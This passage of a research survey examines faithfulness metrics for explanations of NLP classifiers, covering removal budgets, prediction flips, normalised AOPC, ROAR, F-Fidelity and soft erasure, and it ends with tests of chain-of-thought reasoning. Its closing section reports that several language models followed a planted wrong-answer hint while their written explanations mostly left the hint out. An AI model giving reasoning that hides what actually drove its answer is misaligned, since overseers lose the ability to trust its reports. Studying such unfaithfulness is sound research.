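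They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity, but their figures for unattacked texts do show a pattern. On SST-2 and the climate tweets, fidelity never moved by more than four points. On the two toxicity datasets, it rose in all 16 cases, sometimes sharply. For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, it went from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9, depending on the attack.

Since fidelity can't exceed the share of texts that flip, a score of 86.9 means that at least 86.9% of the comments changed class under masking. Before the training, only 6% did. The training more likely changed how the classifier labels text full of gaps than improved the explanations, which came from integrated gradients both times. That change may even make the classifier a worse toxicity filter.

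Fidelity was usually higher on attacked texts than on ordinary ones. Before any adversarial training, BERT scored 49.1 on ordinary SST-2 sentences and between 69.0 and 87.9 on attacked ones. An attack changes a prediction by altering as few words as possible, so the new prediction depends heavily on those words. If the explanation ranks them first, masking them soon restores the original class. For RoBERTa on the climate tweets, however, fidelity fell for three of the four attacks.

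Masking can also work as an attack. In a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela, replacing "vote" with "election" changed BERT's prediction from world news to business, and so did masking "vote". The item is still world news, so a model that kept its prediction would have been more robust but scored worse on fidelity. Crothers and colleagues therefore prefer to call this property "sensitivity to iterative masking" rather than faithfulness.

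They make three recommendations:

1. Don't compare models with methods that assume every model responds consistently to partly masked text.
2. Consider the dataset. If removing words shouldn't change the correct class, resistance to masking may be a strength.
3. Ask whether it's desirable for a model to rely on a few words at all, since robustness or fairness may matter more.

They still accept these metrics for comparing explanations of a single model. Their evidence supports the first two recommendations well, but they go too far in describing the responses to masking as specific to a model's initialisation. They cite Zafar and colleagues, who compared the explanations of their two trained copies but reported flip points for only one. Neither paper therefore shows how much the average flip point would change if only the random starting values changed.

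### Calibration and class bias

We can use the ten-word review to show which differences between models affect which metric. This is easier if we express the model's output as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "positive". The log-odds are zero when *p* is 0.5, so in a two-class model the prediction flips when they change sign.

Suppose three other models rank the words as before and differ only in their log-odds. One has log-odds half as large at every step, so it is always less confident. The other two lean towards "positive", one with log-odds 0.3 higher at every step and the other with log-odds 0.7 higher.

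| Model | Flip point, A | Flip point, B | Comprehensiveness at 20%, A | Comprehensiveness at 20%, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Log-odds halved | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 added | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 added | Never flips | Never flips | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Halving the log-odds doesn't change their sign, so both flip points stay the same. But it lowers comprehensiveness by about a quarter, even though the model relies on the same words in the same order. A model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right, can therefore distort a comparison based on probabilities without affecting one based on flips.

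A lean towards one class affects both metrics, but it affects flips more abruptly. Adding 0.3 means that A needs four words instead of three and B needs seven instead of five. Adding 0.7 prevents any flip, so fidelity drops to zero for both explanations, while comprehensiveness still ranks B above A. Neither metric reverses its order of A and B within a row, but comparing numbers across rows causes problems.

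Calibrating both models before comparing their probabilities may not solve even part of the problem. Calibration normally uses ordinary texts, and a model that is well calibrated on those may still be badly calibrated on masked ones.

### Normalised AOPC

Even two perfectly faithful explanations can get different scores if one model spreads its decision over more features. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

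*f*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄

*f*₂ = 0.0*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄

When every feature is 1, both models output 1.0, and the correct attribution of each feature is its weight. Removing the features of *f*₁ one by one, from most to least important, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For *f*₂ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores better only because most of its weight is on one feature.

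Scores also depend on how a model combines features. Removing one of two features has no effect if the model needs only one of them, but changes the prediction if it needs both. In another pair of models that differ only in this respect, the highest possible average fall was 0.6 for the model that needs only one feature and 0.925 for the model that needs both.

Edin and colleagues suspect that flip-based metrics have the same problem, and it occurs with their linear models. If an output below 0.5 counts as a flip, *f*₂ flips after one feature (a flip point of 0.25) and *f*₁ after two (0.5), even though both explanations are exactly right.

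Their solution is to measure where a score lies between the worst and best that any ordering could achieve for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The paper's equation mistakenly puts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm uses the correct form. Comprehensiveness is computed by removing features from most to least important, and sufficiency by removing them in the opposite order. A perfect ordering then gets a comprehensiveness of 1 on every model, and the best possible sufficiency is 0.

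The limits vary a lot. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but mediocre for the BERT classifier.

### What normalising costs

The exact version tries every ordering of the features. Twelve words have about 479 million orderings, which is why Edin and colleagues used this version only for texts of up to twelve features. A better search could need much less computation, because the model's output depends only on which words are masked, and twelve words have only 4,096 subsets. But a text of a hundred words has far too many subsets for an exact search.

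For longer texts, they use beam search, which builds the orderings one feature at a time and keeps only the best *B* partial orderings at each step. This takes about *B* × *N*² model runs for *N* features, compared with *N* for an ordinary AOPC. With *B* = 5, a text of 100 features needs about 50,000 runs, which took around a minute for BERT on a data-centre GPU. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. The limits can be reused for every attribution method tested on the same model and texts.

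A beam size of five was enough for most datasets, and on short texts it gave nearly the same rankings as the exact search. AG News needed a beam size of 1,000, even though its texts are fairly short. Edin and colleagues suggest that some words there affect the prediction only when removed together, but they didn't confirm this. A beam that is too narrow can miss the best ordering and make an explanation look closer to perfect than it is.

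### How much the rankings changed

Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalising, using twelve language models and eight attribution methods. The table gives the Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means that the order stayed the same:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Attribution methods, comprehensiveness | Attribution methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
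| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that normalising reversed the order of about three in eight pairs of models. On the three sentiment datasets, though, normalising hardly changed the order of the models by comprehensiveness, and on SNLI (which asks whether one sentence follows from another) it didn't change their order by sufficiency at all.

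The order of the attribution methods was more stable, as expected. Normalising rescales all scores for a given text and model in the same way, so it cannot change the order of the methods on that text. The order can change only when scores are averaged over texts, because each text has its own limits.

Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare models by unnormalised AOPC, including *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*. They tested public models instead of repeating those studies, so the eleven conclusions are now in doubt but not refuted.

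Some differences between models remained after normalising. On Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa one, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues think RoBERTa may fit the assumptions of attribution methods less well, such as the assumption that features act independently. But the limits used for normalising also come from masked texts. If RoBERTa responds erratically to masking, the best ordering may score highly because of those responses, and we shouldn't expect a faithful explanation to match it.

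### Cheaper corrections

Some studies adjust their scores without searching for the limits. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency using the model's output on an empty input. They then divided each score by the score of a random ranking, so a result above 1 means the explanation did better than random.

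These corrections remove some differences between models, but they wouldn't equalise the scores of the two linear models above. Both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all their features are removed, so correcting for the empty input changes nothing. A random ordering has an average AOPC of 0.625 for both. Dividing each model's score by that average gives 1.2 for *f*₁ and 1.44 for *f*₂, so the model that relies on fewer features still looks better explained.

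Zhao and Aletras found large gaps between models with this approach. In French, comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 for a RoBERTa model trained only on French and 1.055 for the multilingual XLM-R. With versions of the metrics that perturb each token in proportion to its importance instead of removing it completely, the scores were 1.095 and 1.099. The gap may have come from how XLM-R responds to complete removal, or the gentler versions may be too insensitive to detect a real difference. We can't tell which from these scores, but it isn't safe to draw a conclusion about two models when it depends this much on how tokens are removed.

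### Pruned language models

Researchers still compare models by raw removal scores. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) masks the highest-ranked 5% to 30% of features in two network designs and treats the larger drop in performance as a sign of more faithful explanations. It also suggests that the design with the larger drop concentrates importance on fewer features, which alone would produce a larger drop. Its comparison with random masking within each network is more informative, and the attributions did better than random in both.

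The most extensive recent comparison is *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), which studies pruning, the removal of parts of a language model to reduce the computation it needs. The researchers removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They then scored LIME and SHAP explanations on 200 texts from each of eight datasets, averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency over budgets of 10% to 50%. The evaluation took more than 6,000 hours on graphics processors.

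Accuracy usually fell by less than six percentage points with up to eight layers removed, while comprehensiveness often fell much more. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful even when accuracy holds up. Their results for LIME on Llama-2, one of the five models, give an idea of how uneven the changes were:

| Layers removed | BoolQ: accuracy | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | RTE: accuracy | RTE: comprehensiveness | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: comprehensiveness |
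|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.628 | 0.092 | 0.494 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.779 | 0.294 | 0.614 | 0.153 | 0.491 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.599 | 0.179 | 0.491 | 0.123 |
| 12 | 0.747 | 0.076 | 0.596 | 0.217 | 0.491 | −0.012 |
| 16 | 0.646 | −0.004 | 0.581 | 0.209 | 0.491 | 0.246 |

With eight layers removed, comprehensiveness had fallen by more than half on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and nearly doubled on RTE (whether one text follows from another). On SST-2, accuracy was 0.491 at every level of pruning, which suggests the pruned model gave nearly every sentence the same label, yet comprehensiveness still ranged from −0.012 to 0.246. LIME probably didn't become unfaithful with twelve layers removed and faithful again with sixteen, since the model wasn't really doing the task.

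Changes in confidence could explain much of this. Tropeano and colleagues say that lower confidence tends to reduce both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and sufficiency did often fall, which counts as an improvement. In the ten-word example, halving the log-odds also lowers B's comprehensiveness from 0.40 to 0.29 and its sufficiency from 0.25 to 0.21, even though the explanation hasn't changed. Tropeano and colleagues also measured calibration and found that pruning worsened it on most datasets for Mistral and both Llama models, so the models being compared differed in a property that distorts scores based on probabilities.

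The study doesn't normalise its scores, although two of its four authors also worked on *Normalized AOPC*. Normalising them for every pruned version would have added a lot of computation to an already demanding experiment. A less demanding check would have been to score a random order on each version, to see whether LIME's advantage over the random order shrank along with LIME's score.

The results support the advice to test more than accuracy after pruning, since a model can keep its accuracy and still respond very differently when words are removed. They don't show that LIME and SHAP describe the pruned models less faithfully.

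## Can a metric avoid unnatural inputs and the choice of where to stop?

Every removal metric relies on the model's response to an input with parts removed. A classifier trained on complete film reviews has probably never seen one with half its words masked, so such a review is out-of-distribution. If the probability of the predicted class falls, the masked words may have been important, or the model may just be responding badly to unfamiliar text.

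The stopping rule affects how unnatural the text becomes. Masking one word in ten leaves most of a review intact, but the prediction may not flip until most of the words are gone. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the flip-based DFFOT removed roughly 40% to 60% of the average text before stopping. A small fixed budget can also damage the text heavily, because sufficiency at 10% keeps only that 10% and removes the other 90%.

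For some models, even 10% is too much. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, measured the accuracy of several classifiers with part of each input masked. They then fine-tuned a copy of each classifier on randomly masked inputs and measured again:

| Classifier | Version | Nothing masked | 5% masked | 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small photographs | Original | 73.2% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
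| | Fine-tuned | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| LSTM, film-review sentences | Original | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| | Fine-tuned | 82.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Transformer, film-review sentences | Original | 80.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| | Fine-tuned | 80.7% | 81.1% | 78.9% |

The original ResNet loses 31 points of accuracy when 10% of the image is missing, but its fine-tuned copy loses almost none. The other 90% must still contain enough information, so nearly all of the original's loss comes from unfamiliarity. The LSTM, an older type of text network, loses about three points with or without fine-tuning, so unfamiliarity hardly affects it. The Transformer loses 7.6 points and its fine-tuned copy loses 1.8, which suggests that most of the original's loss also comes from unfamiliarity.

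### What is wrong with an unnatural input?

Hooker and colleagues made the best-known version of the objection in 2019. They argued that when removing parts of the inputs lowers a model's accuracy, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks information or is reacting to a kind of input it never trained on.

Hase, Xie and Bansal argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this is incomplete. They say the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because the output changed when the tester replaced some words. A model trained on masked text would have been a different model.

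Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on unnatural inputs don't tell people what they expect to learn, which is how the model came to treat certain words as evidence. That should depend on the model's training data, but on inputs unlike that data, its response depends more on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

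They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. As an invented example, suppose two copies of the model both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. If one copy happens to give the lone mask 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.05 and the class never flips. If the other gives it 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.75 and the class flips at once. Both stopping rules therefore score the copies very differently, even though the copies may have learned the same thing about "superb".

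This is a good reason not to treat such scores as measures of what a model learned. It matters less to someone who only wants to know how a particular model responds to missing words, because the accidents are part of that model too.

### Choosing a better way to remove words

The simplest remedy is to remove tokens in a way that disturbs the model less. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared five ways of removing them. They used accuracy to gauge how familiar the damaged text was to the model.

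Replacing missing tokens with a mask token or excluding their positions from the model's attention preserved accuracy best. For BERT on SST-2, setting the word vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same dataset, deleting the tokens lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than excluding them from attention.

The most natural-looking replacement did worst. It fills the gaps with words that are likely under a language model and averages the classifier's predictions over different fillings. Its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method, perhaps because the new words add new evidence. A natural-looking replacement is therefore not enough if it also changes what the text says.

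### Retraining on masked data

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to make the damaged inputs familiar. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it from images to text:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every text in the dataset.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text and train a new classifier on the result.
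3. Measure the new classifier's accuracy on masked texts.
4. Repeat for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, then run the whole procedure with randomly chosen tokens.

If accuracy is lower than with random masking, the attribution has identified information needed for the task. Each new classifier has trained on masked text, so unfamiliarity with masked input can't explain the difference.

If accuracy isn't lower, ROAR is inconclusive. For example, a review might read "The movie is great. I really liked it." An explanation may correctly mark "great" as the word the first classifier relied on, but a new classifier trained without that word can learn to use "liked" and do just as well.

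The recursive version by Madsen and colleagues deals with this by computing a new attribution after every round of training. If the new classifier relies on "liked", a faithful method should now rank that word first, so the next round masks it along with the words masked in earlier rounds.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features. Only four carried information about the class, and each of those made the other three redundant. With a linear model's weights as the attribution, the recursive version matched the known best removal order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

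They then tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and they found the extra computation rarely worthwhile. On a dataset of long clinical notes about diabetes, plain gradients beat random masking only in the recursive version.

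The obvious drawback is the amount of computation. With nine masking levels and five random seeds, evaluating one attribution method means training 45 classifiers for each dataset and model design. Madsen and colleagues consider this feasible for small models, difficult for large language models, and infeasible for slow attribution methods such as SHAP.

Retraining also changes the test so that it can show whether an attribution method tends to find useful information, but not whether a particular explanation is faithful to a particular model. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labelled one review positive gets an average over a dataset, measured on other classifiers. The recursive version also replaces the explanation at every step, so by the fifth round it tests a new explanation of a classifier trained on texts with 40% of their tokens masked.

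The positions of the gaps can also reveal the class, and Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work on this leak. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained classifier can learn to recognise the bird from that shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the explanation gets a poor score even though it is good.

ROAR still needs a grid of budgets. Madsen and colleagues summarise the curve by the area between it and the random curve, which gives each budget equal weight. Masking one token per round instead of 10% of the text changed their figures but not their conclusions. Replacing the grid with a prediction flip wouldn't work well, because switching classifiers may itself change the prediction, as sometimes happened with Zafar and colleagues' paired copies.

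### Training on masked inputs from the start

Hase and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by preparing the model in advance. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. People use this same model, so the tester can score individual explanations of its actual predictions.

This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged texts and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

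It also changed the faithfulness scores considerably. The table shows some of them as percentages, averaged over four budgets from 5% to 50%:

| Dataset and explanation | Sufficiency, standard model | Sufficiency, trained on masks | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Comprehensiveness, trained on masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
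| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. On SNLI, Anchors has better sufficiency than LIME for the standard model but worse sufficiency for the model trained on masked inputs, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. So how a model was trained can change which explanation method appears more faithful.

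Hase and colleagues attribute the worse scores to the fact that it is harder to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1 when the inputs are familiar. That probably explains some of the change. But a model that often has to predict the label from a few random words may also learn to use backup evidence, so removing its main evidence would do less harm. Comprehensiveness would then fall because the model actually relies on more words.

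One paper recommends searching directly for the explanation with the best scores once a model has trained on masked inputs. Its search method beat random search on every dataset in the comparison. But a metric used to choose an explanation can't also serve as an independent check on it.

The remedy is fairly easy for a developer who plans ahead, but applying it to a model already in use means replacing that model. It also leaves open how much to remove, because both the training and the scores use a preset grid. A flip-based metric could benefit more than comprehensiveness does at small budgets, since the training covers texts with up to 95% of their tokens missing, but Hase and colleagues didn't test one.

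### F-Fidelity: a fine-tuned copy and limited removal

Zheng and colleagues combine brief training with a limit on the damage. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with up to a share β of their features randomly masked, and by default β is 10%. Given an explanation that names *s* features, they remove a random selection of those instead of all of them. In an input with *n* features, the number removed is about

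min(α × *s*, β × *n*)

where α is 50% by default. For a 200-word review and a 20-word explanation, the tester removes ten of the 20 words. If the explanation names 100 words, half would be 50, but the limit allows only 20. The tester repeats the random removal 50 times and records how much the copy's accuracy falls. A second score removes features that the explanation did not name, under the same limit.

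To test the metric, they took an explanation from an established method and added increasing amounts of noise, which gave them six versions in a known order of quality. The table shows how well each metric recovered that order when it removed the named features. A correlation of −1 means exactly the right order, and 1 means exactly the wrong one:

| Classifier, data and explanation | Remove all named features | ROAR | Limited removal only | F-Fidelity |
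|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| LSTM, SST-2, integrated gradients | −1.00 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Transformer, SST-2, integrated gradients | −0.94 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |

GradCAM and SmoothGrad are attribution methods for images. On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM, ROAR almost always ranked noisier explanations above cleaner ones. Limited removal alone ordered the explanations perfectly in four of the five rows, so most of the improvement comes from damaging the input less. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only in the row where every other metric failed.

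Removing all the named features already worked nearly perfectly on text. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are fairly robust to missing words, and they recommend the simpler metric for robust models. The result is encouraging, but the classifiers were small, and telling a clean explanation from a noisy copy is easier than choosing between LIME and SHAP. ICE's results on larger language models sometimes reversed when the testers changed how they removed words.

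F-Fidelity evaluates an explanation of the original model by testing a fine-tuned copy, and the two models can differ even on complete inputs. Fine-tuning lowered one image classifier's accuracy from 50.3% to 46.9% and raised that of a fault-detection model from 82.2% to 86.4%. An explanation that is right about the original can therefore score badly. F-Fidelity does use the same copy for every explanation method, though, and fine-tunes it with random masks that don't depend on any of them, so the copy can't learn to recognise a method's pattern of gaps.

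The limit β is a budget set in advance. It would also leave a flip-based metric with little to measure, because many predictions won't flip when at most 10% of the input is missing.

Zheng and colleagues also show that their metric can indicate how large an explanation should be, under strong assumptions: the features fall into tiers, all features in a tier matter equally, and the explanation ranks them correctly. As *s* grows towards the size of the top tier, the score rises because the tester removes more top-tier features. Once the limit applies, a larger *s* only dilutes the selection with weaker features, and the score falls. The peak indicates the size of the top tier.

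With the default settings, however, the proof guarantees a fall only once *s* exceeds both the size of the top tier and 20% of the input. If the decisive features make up 5% of a text, the peak could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The proof also assumes the ranking is correct, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

### Erasing part of every word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use neither a fixed budget nor a prediction flip. Their soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency damage every word in proportion to its score. They did this partly because the usual metrics treat all the words in the top *k* alike. For example, when *k* is two, an attribution that ranks "like" first and "movie" second gets the same score as one that ranks them the other way round.

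Let *a* be a token's importance, between 0 and 1. For soft comprehensiveness, the tester sets each number in the token's vector to zero with probability *a*, and for soft sufficiency with probability 1 − *a*. A token with an importance of 0.8 therefore loses about 80% of its vector in the comprehensiveness test and 20% in the sufficiency test. The tester then runs the model on the altered vectors *x*′ and calculates

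soft comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)) / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(blank)]

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)) / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(blank)]

Higher is better for both. In the ten-word review, the model's probability is 0.95 for the full text and 0.35 for the blank one. If the altered vectors in the comprehensiveness test give 0.65, the score is (0.95 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.35), or 0.5. The formulas work only if the blank input has a lower probability than the full text. Texts that don't meet this condition are a problem here, much as inputs whose predictions don't flip are a problem for flip-based metrics.

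Zhao and Aletras point out that ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no obviously right budget. In their normalised versions, scores tended to rise as the budget included more words, but the metrics' ability to distinguish real attributions from random ones (their diagnosticity) didn't improve. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, a budget of 30% gave higher scores than 20% but lower diagnosticity.

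They compared the soft metrics with the usual ones, averaged over five budgets, using five attribution methods. These are the diagnosticity results:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 40.9% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 46.7% |
| Evidence Inference | 31.5% | 62.8% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| AG News | 41.6% | 64.9% | 38.5% | 29.4% |
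| MultiRC | 43.4% | 40.6% | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Average | 39.4% | 52.9% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

The soft metrics do better on average, but soft comprehensiveness is barely above the 50% expected by chance and soft sufficiency is below it. Some of the improvement may come from the soft metrics producing fewer ties, which count as failures. Chan and colleagues' figure for comprehensiveness on BERT was 76.7%, so the results also depend heavily on the models, attribution methods and normalisation in the experiment.

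It's also unclear how natural the altered inputs are. Zhao and Aletras describe their procedure as a special case of dropout, a training technique that sets random values inside a network to zero. A model may therefore have been trained with similar alterations, but a vector with 80% of its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word.

### How much text survives?

Soft erasure has no explicit budget, but the size of the attribution's scores sets one. An attribution that gives every word a score of 1 doesn't distinguish important words from unimportant ones. Yet the sufficiency test then keeps the whole text, the comprehensiveness test erases all of it, and both formulas give a perfect score of 1.

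This could explain one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news item to which integrated gradients gave nearly equal scores throughout. The attribution got 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency, but did slightly worse than random scores on the usual versions of both metrics. Uniformly high scores would produce the same result, though Zhao and Aletras take the example as a sign that the soft metrics make better use of the full set of scores.

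Huang and Chan raised the general objection in 2026 for decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time. The objection explains why random attributions scored so well in their uncorrected test. That test keeps or erases each word's entire vector, so the expected share of words kept equals the mean attribution score. Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best results on IMDB under both uncorrected metrics, but it kept 62 words on average, more than any other method except random attributions.

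To equalise that share, their corrected metrics, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raise every score to a power α (unrelated to the α in F-Fidelity), chosen so that

1/*m* × Σ *s*ᵢ^α = π, summed over the *m* words

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 1.16 of four words on average. Raising them to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 1.8 words on average, so π is 0.45. If an attribution gives every word the same score, each score now becomes π, so the attribution no longer gets a perfect score.

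The correction works poorly for attributions with many exact zeros, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If seven of ten words score zero, the other three can't raise the mean above 0.3, so the tester can't compare that attribution with others at π = 0.5.

The parameter π is again a budget, the expected share of words to keep for sufficiency or to remove for comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan use 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve, just as Petsiuk and colleagues average over every budget in a deletion curve. With 15 random draws at each value, one score takes 285 model runs for each token explained, compared with five for ordinary comprehensiveness.

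Equalising the amount of text doesn't make the text natural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. Their results contain a clear sign of this. Soft comprehensiveness is 1 when the altered text moves the model's output as far as a blank input does. On BoolQ, with one of their two language models, every method scored between 1.56 and 2.40. A partly erased text contains more information than a blank one, so a larger shift can't come from missing information alone. The BoolQ scores also put Grad-ELLM first for that model, with an average of 0.919 over five datasets. Without BoolQ, it would rank behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT.

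Huang and Chan also tried fixing the model's attention weights at their values for the original text, so that damaged words can't change which parts of the text the model attends to. This isolates the contribution of each word's content, but it also makes the model process text in a way it never normally does. With the weights fixed, Grad-ELLM no longer had the highest average comprehensiveness for that model.

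### Models that already know masked text

A model that trains on masked text for other reasons needs no special preparation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns by restoring masked tokens. During training, the share of masked tokens varies from none to all. They argue that the model therefore learns what "no information at this position" means, so inputs with features removed are in-distribution "by construction".

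If they are right, the model explained is also the model tested, and a flip after 70% of the words are gone is as trustworthy as one after 10%. However, the random masks used in training will rarely hide exactly the most informative words. The solution also works only for models built this way. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

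Making masked texts familiar to the model wouldn't settle where to stop. Even if the model handled every one perfectly, the curves could still cross, as they do for the ten-word review.

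## How are these choices made for explanations written in words?

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. When it writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers call the text a chain of thought. They test it by removing reasoning steps, instead of words or pixels, and recording either the final answer or its probability.

Unlike an attribution, a chain of thought doesn't rank its steps by importance, so testers usually cut from the end or remove one step at a time. Another difference is that the model reads the chain when it produces the answer. The test therefore measures whether the answer depends on that text, since the model may have got the answer from the question alone.

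### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues proposed several tests in 2023 that later studies still use. In one, called early answering, the tester cuts off the chain of thought partway and asks for the answer immediately. The original test counts the chain as unfaithful if this answer matches the one given with the full chain. The amount removed is a budget. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, for example, Zaman and Srivastava keep only the first third of the characters.

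The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots. In another test, the tester inserts a mistake and lets the model rewrite the rest of the chain. In a third, the tester paraphrases the reasoning. A changed answer in this test is evidence that the chain is unfaithful, because the meaning should be the same.

An unchanged answer after early answering is hard to interpret, because the model may not have needed the chain or the steps that were kept may have been enough. If a four-step chain reaches its conclusion in the second step, cutting the last two steps changes nothing, even if the model needed the first two. Cutting the chain after each step in turn would show this, but the result would still depend on the order in which the model wrote the steps.

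### Removing one step at a time

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested individual reasoning steps in three closed models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a dataset modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and wrote out their reasoning. According to the paper, the researchers then took one reasoning step at a time, replaced its content in the question with "REDACTED" and ran the model again. This is close to a removal test on the input, with the written reasoning used to choose what to remove.

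Their main measure, causal density, is the average share of steps whose removal changes the answer. It was about 0.10 for all three models, so roughly nine in ten removals left the answer unchanged. Some of the changed answers may be due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which usually involve some randomness.

Afolabi and colleagues also compared two rates. The damage rate is the share of removals that make the answer wrong, among questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the share that make the answer right, among questions it first got wrong. For ChatGPT, the rescue rate was 0.28 higher than the damage rate. They conclude that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them.

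That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two rates have different denominators. ChatGPT first got 92 questions right and eight wrong, and its average accuracy fell by two percentage points when steps were missing. If every question has equal weight, these figures imply a damage rate of about 5% and a rescue rate of about 33%. Removing steps therefore spoiled more answers (about 4.6 on average) than it corrected (about 2.7). For the other two models, the confidence interval for the difference between the rates includes zero.

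Removing steps also can't reveal what the chain leaves out, since every step could affect the answer even if the chain never mentions the factor that decided it. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases.

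### Four steps that each matter a little

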